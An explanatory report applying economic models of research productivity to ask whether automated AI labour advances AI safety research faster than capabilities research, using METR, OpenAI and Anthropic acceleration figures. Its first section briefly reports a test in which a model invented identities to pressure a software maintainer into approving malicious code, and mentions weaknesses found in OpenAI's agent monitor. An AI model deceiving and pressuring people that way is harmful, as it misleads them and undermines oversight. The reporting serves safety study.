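# Returns to research effort in AI safety and AI capabilities: does a young field gain more from automated labour?

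## The two research fields and the question of returns

Returns to research effort are the progress a field gains from each additional unit of work. They differ between fields and change as a field ages. A new field often has simple questions that nobody has tried yet, while an old one may need large teams and costly equipment for each further step. These differences now matter in practice because artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a growing share of AI research, and the companies that run them choose what they work on. Their labour can go to capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computation, or to safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Whether automation helps safety research keep up with capabilities research depends partly on how much labour each field gets and partly on how much progress each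 field makes with it.

### What each field does

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Its examples of capabilities work include collecting data, inventing training procedures, designing better chips and building tools for models to use. One participant, an employee of a frontier AI company (a company that builds the most capable models), described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, practice tasks that a future model learns from by trial and error. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, is another recent piece of capabilities research.

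For this report's purposes, the largest part of safety research is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers, for instance, study a neural network's internal activity to work out what it is computing. Other safety researchers test how models behave under pressure. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on the news site Bot Mutiny, links to two cases. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found weaknesses in it.

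The two fields are hard to separate because some methods serve both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers developed the method for language models partly to convey goals that are hard to write down, and companies then used it to turn raw text predictors into assistants that people would pay for. Using one language model to grade another's output also serves both fields. Toner and colleagues list filtering training data, safety training and marking solutions to problems among its uses.

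Researchers use the term "AI R&D" differently. Toner and colleagues use it for work that improves capabilities, while *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes safety and security research. Estimates of how much AI R&D is now automated can therefore cover different kinds of work.

### People, papers and money

About 620 people, in full-time equivalents, worked at organisations doing technical AI safety research in September 2025. The comparable figure for 2022 was about 300, and a curve fitted to the years since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year. (Roughly 500 more worked on policy, governance and advocacy, which are outside the definition used here.)

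These numbers are uncertain and probably too low. They leave out many academics, as well as company staff who do safety work under other job titles. The list behind them has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, which seems low for companies of that size. It also has 10 technical staff at one university centre, but a researcher there put the number at 18. The true total could plausibly be twice as high.

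The number of safety publications has grown much faster. In 2019, 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted at a group of machine learning conferences concerned safety, or one in 300. In 2024, 370 of 8,905 did, or one in 24, and the number of safety papers in 2026 was more than a hundred times that of 2019. An automated classifier sorted the papers, and a stricter definition of "safety" would give lower counts. Some of the growth may also come from researchers relabelling work they were already doing.

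Capabilities research has no headcount of even this quality. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ thousands of people, but those totals include sales staff and lawyers. Toner and colleagues say that public evidence on automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Chan and colleagues list researcher headcount and the distribution of computation among the things companies should start to track. If 6,000 people at the leading companies did capabilities research, a figure assumed only to give a sense of scale, they would outnumber safety researchers by about ten to one. Counting universities and smaller developers would raise that ratio.

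Research spending is even harder to measure. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold during 2026. Revenue isn't research spending, though it pays for computation. If capabilities budgets have followed revenue even loosely, they have grown far faster than the number of safety researchers.

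There is no agreed total for spending on safety, because much of it happens inside companies, as salaries and computation for experiments. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic named the allocation of computation as one of three things labs should report, and published a snapshot of its own figures. An outside check would help. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned one at Anthropic for the split between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

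Past effort, meaning all the research labour a field has used so far, is more uncertain than current effort. If a field has grown at a steady rate, its past effort is roughly its current effort divided by its growth rate. With 620 people and growth of 21% a year (0.19 as a continuous rate), technical safety had used about 3,300 researcher-years by late 2025. Doubling the headcount would double this estimate.

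Estimates of total past research effort in capabilities depend on where the count starts. Counting only work on large language models gives a much smaller total than including all of machine learning since the 1950s, and both choices are defensible. Capabilities is well ahead of safety under almost any choice, but an estimate of the size of the lead could easily be several times too high or too low.

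### How much research machines did by late 2026

Automated labour is research done by AI agents, measured in the human researcher-years it would replace. An agent here is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor and a computing cluster, to carry out a task with many steps without a person directing each one.

The counting is difficult because research involves different jobs. Toner and colleagues separate the tasks typical of research scientists (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, choosing among ideas) from those of research engineers (writing code, monitoring experiments, fixing bugs). At the time of their workshop, most of AI's value came from helping with engineering tasks. An agent that fixes a thousand bugs saves a lot of engineering time, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

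OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on tasks. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finish such work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

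Success rates and costs varied widely around the averages. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but at 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users. The heaviest users among the researchers ran up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The percentages cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and judge the results, so these figures don't mean that AI does 46% of the company's research.

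On a whole research project, agents did much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI had agents try to discover on their own a training improvement as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique that human researchers had published but the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of that technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

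Task success and lines of code are both indirect measures of whether AI models are improving faster than before. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team from METR spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 that number had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving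 its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR on much of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted these limits but still thought the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The size of the effect surprised some close observers. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands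 for recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI).

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, drew a stronger conclusion from it. Doubling the pace of progress, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, requires speeding up the researchers by much more than two. The reasoning goes in steps:

1. Progress in capabilities comes from better software and from more computation for training. If only the software part speeds up, it has to more than double for the total to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which is what the arithmetic gives if software supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times.
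2. Better software needs both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the speed of software progress varies with the square root of labour when computation is fixed. Going 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the boost needed today is larger than the boost needed at the start. Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

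That last number means that every researcher works ten times as fast, which is worth more than a team ten times the size. Anthropic's staff informally give a similar figure, about 12 times, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

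Cotra also read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. METR's official position was milder. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

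The main challenge so far concerns how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed to the computation used for experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong reason to buy them more computation, and part of the speed-up then comes from that. Tadepalli used a model in which software progress varies with labour to the power 0.55 and research computation to the power 0.45. With those exponents, making progress 2.5 times as fast takes about 5.3 times the labour if research computation stays fixed, but only 2.5 times as much of each if both grow together. After correcting for the growth in research computation, Tadepalli estimated that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

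All of these measures of progress track capabilities. OpenAI holds that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. That may well be right, but nobody has measured a speed-up in safety research the way METR measured one at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues observed in March 2026 that it was unclear whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. So the case for expecting automated labour to help one field more than the other has to rest mostly on argument.

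### The argument from easy problems

The optimistic argument has three premises:

1. Safety research has had little past effort compared with capabilities research.
2. A field with little past effort still has many easy problems, so a unit of labour buys more progress there than in a heavily worked field.
3. Automated labour can solve those easy problems.

If all three hold, a unit of automated labour produces more progress in safety than in capabilities. The opposing argument is that the most important safety problems are conceptual. On this view, the hard part is deciding what to aim for or whether an answer is right, so extra labour produces little progress even if few people have worked on these problems.

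## How economists model ideas that get harder to find

Both arguments are about how returns to research change as a field ages. Economists have studied that question for decades, mostly in industries with far better records than AI research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence by comparing how fast technologies improved with how many people worked on improving them.

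### What Bloom and colleagues measured

In each case, research productivity is a technology's percentage growth in a year divided by that year's research effort. Growth is measured with an indicator such as the density of transistors on a chip. Research effort is research spending divided by researchers' wages, so that it behaves like a headcount. Suppose 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and forty years later it takes 1,000 researchers to get the same 2%. Research productivity has then fallen tenfold.

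Economists measure technology across the whole US economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines don't account for. Since the 1930s, US research effort has risen about 23-fold, while research productivity has fallen about 41-fold. Research productivity fell by more than effort rose because total factor productivity growth also slowed, by a factor of about 1.8. Research productivity has fallen by roughly 5% a year, halving about every 14 years.

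Computer chips are a cleaner case because their rate of improvement hardly changed. Chip density doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law, but by the end of that period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yields of major US crops also grew steadily, by 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine article that disputes the paper's conclusion.

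Bloom and colleagues also studied individual firms and medicine, where they counted the years of life that new treatments saved. According to an OECD report, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar has fallen dramatically. Boeing and Hünermund later applied the same method outside the US and found the same pattern, according to the blog Nintil. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews this work alongside other evidence and finds it striking that improvement takes increasing effort across varied domains.

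The cases are not a random sample. Bloom and colleagues could only use technologies for which they had both a measure of progress and a matching count of researchers, and they dropped many candidates. For instance, they wanted to include the falling price of light but couldn't work out how to count the research behind it, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs.

### Jones's law and its two kinds of diminishing return

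The standard equation for these data comes from Charles Jones, one of the four economists behind the 2020 paper, who proposed it in 1995. An earlier model by Paul Romer had implied that a constant number of researchers produces a constant rate of growth. That didn't fit the US record, in which the number of researchers kept rising and growth didn't. Jones's version is:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

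- A is the level of progress, a number for how far the field has come.
- E is effort, the research labour the field is using now.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed. It depends on the field and on the units.
- λ (lambda), the parallel exponent, gives the response of current speed to more simultaneous labour.
- β (beta), the difficulty exponent, gives the rate at which further proportional progress gets harder as A rises.

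The equation includes two kinds of diminishing returns. The first is duplication, which λ captures. Two teams working at the same time may try the same experiment or wait for the same machine. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises speed by only about 41%. This loss depends on how many people work at once, and it disappears if they work one after another.

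The second is depletion, which β measures. It depends on how much the field has already found, so spreading the work out over time doesn't reduce it. If λ and β are both 1, a field that has doubled its level of progress needs twice the effort to keep growing at the same percentage rate. If β is 3 instead, it needs eight times the effort. In Romer's model, β is 0.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite one meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns from adding researchers and another that found weakly diminishing returns from a larger stock of ideas.

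Over the long run, only the ratio of the two exponents matters. Suppose effort grows at a steady rate g. Progress can settle to a steady rate only if the right-hand side of the equation stops changing, which means that the push from growing effort (λ × g) exactly cancels the drag from growing difficulty (β times the growth rate of A). So:

long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × g = r × g

The ratio r is the returns to research. If r is 0.5, a field whose effort grows by 10% a year improves by 5% a year. If effort stops growing, proportional progress slows towards zero but never reaches it. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the progress debate, points out that stagnation therefore doesn't follow just because ideas get harder to find. A field can offset the growing difficulty for as long as it keeps adding labour.

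The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth of progress by the growth of effort. For chips, an 18-fold rise between 1971 and 2014 is about 6.7% a year, and density grew by about 35% a year, so r is about 5. For crops the same sum gives 0.2 to 0.3. For the US economy, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes a value of about 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues and gets 0.25 in its own replication. (Its estimates for software are higher, with about 0.83 for computer chess.)

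These numbers are not a reliable ranking of fields, because each depends partly on how progress is measured. The r of 5 for chips uses density as the measure. If the useful quantity were the square root of density, the same history would give an r of 2.5. Comparing r between two fields makes sense only if a 1% improvement means something similar in both, which will be a problem for any comparison of safety with capabilities.

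*Must-Read*, a commentary from Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, uses this point to criticise the whole approach. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the first. It therefore finds it unsurprising that the latest doubling took 25 times as many researchers (a figure from an early draft). Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, object on similar grounds using evidence from US agriculture. They accept that research effort has grown much faster than productivity, but argue that this shows ideas are getting harder to find only if an idea is defined as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage.

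The objection is fair as far as the wording goes. To choose units, Erdil and colleagues ask whether exponential growth in effort should eventually produce exponential growth in the measure of progress. If so, Jones's law suits that measure. Chip density and the amount of computation needed for a given AI ability both pass this test, but a score that can't go above 100% does not.

The simple estimate of r also assumes that effort has been growing steadily for a long time. A field with constant effort for twenty years still makes progress, but the estimate is undefined because it divides that progress by zero growth in effort. In new fields, it is also hard to decide whose work to count. If progress grows by 20% a year, the number of specialists by 40%, and the number of researchers in the wider discipline by 10%, the estimate of r is 0.5 when counting only specialists and 2 when counting the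 whole discipline. Erdil and colleagues warn that this gap is largest when a field is new, because the number of specialists starts from a low base.

Long-run data also can't distinguish between two fields with the same r if both are growing steadily. For example, a field with λ = 1 and β = 3 has r = 1/3, and so does a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5. But if effort suddenly rises tenfold, as it might when AI agents arrive, progress speeds up tenfold at once in the first field and only about threefold in the second.

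### A formula for the value of one more researcher

Setting λ to 1 removes duplication and makes the law easy to solve. It also flatters large bursts of labour, so the result is an upper limit on what a sudden influx can do. The derivation takes three steps:

1. With λ = 1, the law can be rearranged so that A^β grows each year by β × θ × E. Each researcher-year adds the same fixed amount to A^β, no matter when it happens.
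2. Adding up all the years, a field that started from almost nothing has A^β = β × θ × S, where S is past effort.
3. Putting this back into the law, θ cancels, and the growth rate of A becomes E/(β × S). Since λ is 1, r is 1/β.

This leaves:

proportional progress per year = r × E/S

One more researcher working for a year therefore adds r/S. The level of progress, A, is proportional to S^r, so each doubling of past effort multiplies A by 2^r. The formula also agrees with the long-run result, because E/S equals g under steady growth.

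We can check the short formula with a small example. Take β = 2 (so r = 0.5), θ = 0.05, and a field with 100 researchers and 1,000 researcher-years of past work. Step 2 gives A² = 100, so A is 10. Jones's law then gives a growth rate of 0.05 × 100/100, or 5% a year, and the short formula gives 0.5 × 100/1,000, also 5%. After a year, S is 1,100 and A is 10.49, a rise of 4.9%. This is slightly below 5% because S grows during the year. One more researcher would add 0.05 percentage points to the growth rate, but only 0.005 points in a field with the same r and 10,000 researcher-years of past work.

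This expresses the second premise of the optimistic argument mathematically. If two fields have the same r, the one with a tenth of the past effort gets ten times the proportional return. This result depends on two conditions.

The first assumption is that the field started from almost nothing. Any useful knowledge it inherited from neighbouring fields counts as past effort. If the field in the example had begun with knowledge worth another 1,000 researcher-years, its growth would be 2.5% instead of 5%. Safety research borrows heavily from machine learning, so its own headcount may understate how many of the easy ideas it has already used up.

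The second is that S isn't tiny. As S approaches zero, r/S grows without limit, so the formula is unreliable for the first handful of people in a field. For example, with r at 0.5 and one researcher-year already done, the formula gives a 50% improvement for the next one, which mostly reflects how little there was to improve.

### Why ideas might get harder to find

The simplest explanation is that researchers solve the easiest problems first. If they can tell roughly which problems are tractable, their successors are left with the harder ones.

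A second explanation, which economists call the burden of knowledge, is that as knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has to learn more before adding anything. This can happen even if the remaining ideas are no harder. Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors' age at first invention and team size both rise as knowledge grows. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a blog post that applies such tests to AI, lists other signs, including narrower specialisation and more citations per paper. It cites Clancy's view that the evidence is fairly strong overall, though mixed on age in the patent data. Even the critical essay *Against the burden of knowledge* grants that authors in academic journals are getting older and that teams are growing.

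These explanations have different implications for automated labour. A model trained on a field's whole literature may be held back much less than a graduate student by the amount there is to learn, but it faces the same shortage of easy problems. To the extent that the burden of knowledge slows old fields, automation should help them more than young ones, which would reduce safety's advantage from being young.

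Samuel Kortum's 1997 model gives a third explanation. Researchers draw new techniques at random, and a draw counts as progress only if it beats the best technique so far. The chance that the next draw sets a record is 1 in 11 after 10 draws and 1 in 1,001 after 1,000 draws. The model doesn't require researchers to know which problems are easy, or the amount they have to learn to grow.

How much each record improves on the last depends on how common very good techniques are. One standard assumption is that the quality of techniques follows a Pareto distribution, as large fortunes do. Each record then improves on the last by the same average percentage, however many records came before. Expected progress per draw then falls as one over the number of past draws, which is the formula r/S again. The more common extremely good techniques are, the higher r is. If very good techniques are rarer than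 a Pareto distribution implies, returns fall faster than r/S.

So blind search leads to the same formula as Jones's law, which is some reassurance that the formula isn't just a convenient curve. However, Kortum's model also assumes that researchers can recognise a better technique when they draw one. They can in chip design, but they could miss one on a conceptual problem, where the hard part is deciding whether an answer is right.

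### Why a new field may start with rising returns

In all three explanations, returns to research fall from the start, which may not match people's experience of very new fields. A new field often lacks a shared vocabulary, standard experiments, software that others can use and agreement about what would count as success. Early researchers spend much of their time developing these, which makes later researchers more productive.

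Most studies of how fields develop describe a series of stages. *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) reviews several such schemes. Braun and colleagues draw a topic's life cycle as an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid middle and a levelling-off. In Alexander Shneider's four stages, scientists first introduce a new subject and a language for it, then build its methods, then use those methods to produce most of the results, and finally preserve and pass on what the field has learned. In the common account, researchers spend the first phase agreeing on basic tenets and building a conceptual framework.

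Suppose r is still 0.5 in the earlier example, but each of the first 500 researcher-years is only a tenth as effective because the tools don't exist yet. One more researcher-year adds 0.1% just before the tools arrive and 1% just after. Returns then decline, and are back at 0.1% after a total of 950 researcher-years. A young field in this position looks unproductive until the tools arrive, then becomes very productive. Extra labour during the slow phase still has value, mostly because it makes the tools arrive sooner.

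The historical evidence fits such a hump only loosely. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) divided each field's life into creation, adoption, peak, early decay and late decay. Papers from the adoption stage had the most citations on average. Authors in the creation stage were on average 8% of the way through their careers and had published across 16.9 fields, compared with 60% and 7.9 fields in late decay.

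*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* examined 1.5 million papers and found that a single type of curve fitted the number of papers over time in 91% of fields. But that curve tracks attention, which can rise and fall with fashion, and citations are a poor measure of progress per researcher. A paper published just before its field peaks would collect more citations than later work even if it were no better, because many readers are about to enter the field.

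*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) tries to measure knowledge more directly. It estimates that about 9% of scientific output supplies about 91% of the knowledge, and that the amount added per publication falls. The decline seems to begin only after a field has built up a certain level of background knowledge, as the hump predicts. All of these results depend on how knowledge is measured.

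Large fields may have a different problem. Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 90 million papers in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, a personal essay by an immunologist, summarises the result: as a field produces more research, new papers have less influence on it and the established canon becomes harder to challenge. This is probably because readers faced with too many papers fall back on well-known ones.

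Good ideas may be in print but go unnoticed, which is a different problem from depletion. It depends on how much a field publishes at once, so a young field could run into it early by growing very fast. Safety publications are already multiplying quickly, and cheap automated labour could add many more. The problem might ease if AI agents also did the reading, but Chu and Evans studied human readers, so their data can't show whether it would.

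Progress in old fields can also speed up again. The chess program Stockfish improved fairly smoothly for years and then jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. The OECD report describes an argument by Guzey and Rischel that technological progress consists mostly of new categories of technology rather than improvements to existing ones. If so, ideas could get harder to find within each category while the next still offers plenty of easy progress. That would strengthen the case for safety as a new category, but capabilities researchers open new categories too.

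### The objection that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find

The discussion so far assumes that when progress per researcher falls, research is the cause. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption with records covering all US private-sector employers and their patents from 1977 to 2021. They argue that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth instead of observing them directly.

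Research productivity can appear to collapse even when scientists are doing as well as ever. In an example from Asterisk, agricultural research produces better seeds every year but farmers don't buy them, so yields stagnate while research spending rises.

Fort and colleagues therefore split the chain in two. They used patents to study the first link, from research to ideas. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, and so did breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Within a given firm, 10% more research spending went with about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more at the end, though they don't claim that these relationships are causal. Earlier researchers had found that patents per researcher were falling, but Fort and colleagues find that pattern only among publicly traded companies,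 which account for a shrinking share of patents.

The second link, from ideas to growth, had not weakened either. In the late 1970s, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But growth not explained by firms' patents, size and age declined from the early 1990s. The researchers suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas. Asterisk attributes the decline to markets in which less productive firms have been gaining ground on more productive ones.

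In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reach a compatible result for US manufacturing in a different way. They find that the returns to research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that rivals' inventions made each firm's research obsolete sooner. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues more generally that many combinations of duplication, depletion and weak links between ideas and output would make the equations fit the same data, and that Bloom and colleagues attribute the whole gap to β.

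The best reply distinguishes a flow from a growth rate. Say 100 researchers produce 100 patents a year. That is 10% growth when the existing stock is 1,000 patents, but only 5% when the stock is 2,000. Patents per researcher haven't changed, yet each 1% of growth takes twice the effort. In Jones's law, this is the case β = 1. Patents per researcher can even rise while β is positive, as long as β is below 1.

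Fort and colleagues note that more patents a year need not mean faster growth in the stock of patents, but report that the total US stock has in fact been growing faster. Research spending roughly tripled over the same period, however, so the growth rate would also have had to triple to show that β is zero. If patent counts are a fair measure of progress, their evidence suggests an r of 1 or more, well above the 0.3 estimated from economic growth. They also concede that patents are only a subset of ideas, and that unpatented ideas could matter more and have become scarcer.

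*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, an essay in the same debate, argues that ideas get harder to find in Jones's sense, but that people also get better at finding them, and that the growth rate depends on the balance between the two. This middle position seems about right.

How far the objection applies to AI depends on how progress is measured. It is strongest for total factor productivity and crop yields, which also depend on how farmers, customers and regulators respond to an invention. It is much weaker for chip density, or for the computation needed to reach a given AI ability, which researchers measure directly on the technology. For capabilities, rising research effort per improvement would therefore be fairly direct evidence that ideas are being depleted. Safety has no agreed measure of that kind, so any value of β or r for safety research rests on analogy with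 other fields.

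## When a small amount of past effort makes new labour more productive

Past effort is in the denominator of r/S, so a young field gets a larger percentage gain from each new researcher-year than an old field with the same r. But people who expect automated labour to produce more progress in safety than in capabilities could mean any of three claims:

- One more researcher-year improves safety by a larger percentage than it improves capabilities.
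- Multiplying the labour in both fields by the same factor speeds up safety more.
- The extra progress in safety is worth more.

The small amount of past effort in AI safety supports the claim about researcher-years. It is irrelevant to the claim about speed and doesn't settle the claim about value.

### Adding labour and multiplying it

Suppose past effort is 5,000 researcher-years in safety and 200,000 in capabilities, and that λ and r are both 1 in each field. These numbers are illustrative, and the safety figure is somewhat above the earlier estimate of 3,300. With r at 1, each field's level of progress is proportional to its past effort, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

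One more researcher-year then raises the level of progress by 0.02% in safety and by 0.0005% in capabilities, a fortyfold difference. If AI agents add 50,000 researcher-years to each field, safety's total goes from 5,000 to 55,000 and its level of progress rises 11-fold. The total for capabilities goes from 200,000 to 250,000, and its level of progress rises 1.25-fold.

Safety would keep this advantage even with much worse returns. If r were 0.5 in safety and still 1 in capabilities, the same labour would multiply progress in safety by 3.3. Safety's r would have to fall to about 0.09 for its gain to shrink to 1.25-fold. A critic would therefore have to show that returns are more than a few times lower in safety research than in capabilities research.

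If automation instead doubles each field's past effort, by adding 5,000 researcher-years to safety and 200,000 to capabilities, safety gains no advantage from being younger. With r at 1 in both fields, progress doubles in both. If r is below 1 in safety alone, safety gains less than capabilities, and at an r of 0.5 its progress rises only 1.41-fold.

A field's youth also makes no difference to the immediate speed-up from extra labour. In Jones's law, k times the labour gives k^λ times the speed in either field, whatever its past effort. That speed-up can be much smaller than k. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) modelled a company that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. In that model, moving all the computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, makes safety knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast.

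A young field could still speed up more if its λ were higher. This might happen if it had many separate problems that nobody had started on, so teams rarely duplicated each other's work. But λ could also be lower in a young field, because newcomers might crowd into the few established lines of work. We can't tell which is the case from past effort alone.

Automation could plausibly add labour in either way. If a company gives all its researchers the same AI agents, and the agents make everyone ten times as productive, labour rises tenfold in both fields. If the company instead splits a pool of computing power for agents equally between the fields, both gain the same absolute amount of labour. The table divides 100,000 new researcher-years in four ways, with r at 1 in both fields. The last column gives the value of r at which safety would just match capabilities.

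| Capabilities labour per unit of safety labour | Progress in safety | Progress in capabilities | r at which safety just keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11-fold | 1.25-fold | 0.09 |
| 10 | 2.8-fold | 1.45-fold | 0.36 |
| 40 | 1.49-fold | 1.49-fold | 1 |
| 100 | 1.20-fold | 1.50-fold | 2.2 |

In the example, the ratio of past capabilities effort to past safety effort is 40 to 1. The ratio of current headcounts may be closer to 10 to 1, on the rough figures given earlier. Gan assumes the same ratio for computing power, with 50% going to capabilities research and 5% to safety. At 10 to 1, safety still gains more if its returns are equally good, but it would gain less if its r were as low as the 0.25 to 0.32 estimated for the US economy. The optimistic argument therefore holds only if companies assign similar absolute amounts of labour to both fields. If they keep the present proportions,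 safety loses most or all of its advantage.

The 11-fold figure may also be unreliable because it assumes ten times as much new labour as safety research has had in total. The equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They imply that infinite labour produces infinite progress in finite time.

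A sudden burst of labour also causes duplication, which is absent from the example because λ is 1. Suppose both fields have been growing at 20% a year, so that safety now has 1,000 researchers and capabilities has 40,000, and that the extra 50,000 researcher-years all arrive within one year. With λ at 0.5 and r still at 1, safety advances about 2.9-fold over that year and capabilities about 1.3-fold. Safety loses more to duplication because its labour has risen 51-fold, while labour in capabilities has risen 2.25-fold.

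### Neglectedness

A larger percentage gain isn't necessarily worth more. In the example, one researcher-year produces a proportional gain forty times larger in safety than in capabilities, but it would still be worth more in capabilities if a 1% improvement there were worth more than forty times a 1% improvement in safety. Progress in capabilities could also be a net harm, as Chan and colleagues point out, if capabilities outstrip the safeguards they need.

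Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where money and careers do the most good, has a standard way of separating these questions. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written by a careers advice organisation, splits the good that one more person does into three factors:

- Scale is the good done for each percentage point of the problem solved.
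- Solvability is the share of the problem solved for each percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more person represents.

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra person, because the percentages cancel. 80,000 Hours once scored solvability qualitatively, but in 2017 it redefined solvability as the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*.

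The formula r/S has the same structure. If we measure progress as a percentage improvement instead of a share of the problem solved, solvability becomes r, the percentage gain in progress for each 1% increase in past effort, and neglectedness becomes 1/S. The formula leaves out scale, which is the value of a 1% improvement.

80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by a problem's current staff and annual spending, while r/S uses all past effort. If capabilities has 10 times as many current staff as safety but 40 times as much past effort, the two methods' estimates of how neglected safety is differ by a factor of four. Past effort is harder to count but is a better guide to how many easy problems are left.

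Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arrived at the version with past effort by a different route. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, found that one more unit of resources is worth:

k × B / z

Here B is the benefit of having a solution a year sooner, z is the total invested so far, and k is a measure of tractability. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce the three-factor framework and took the match as some evidence that the framework is robust.

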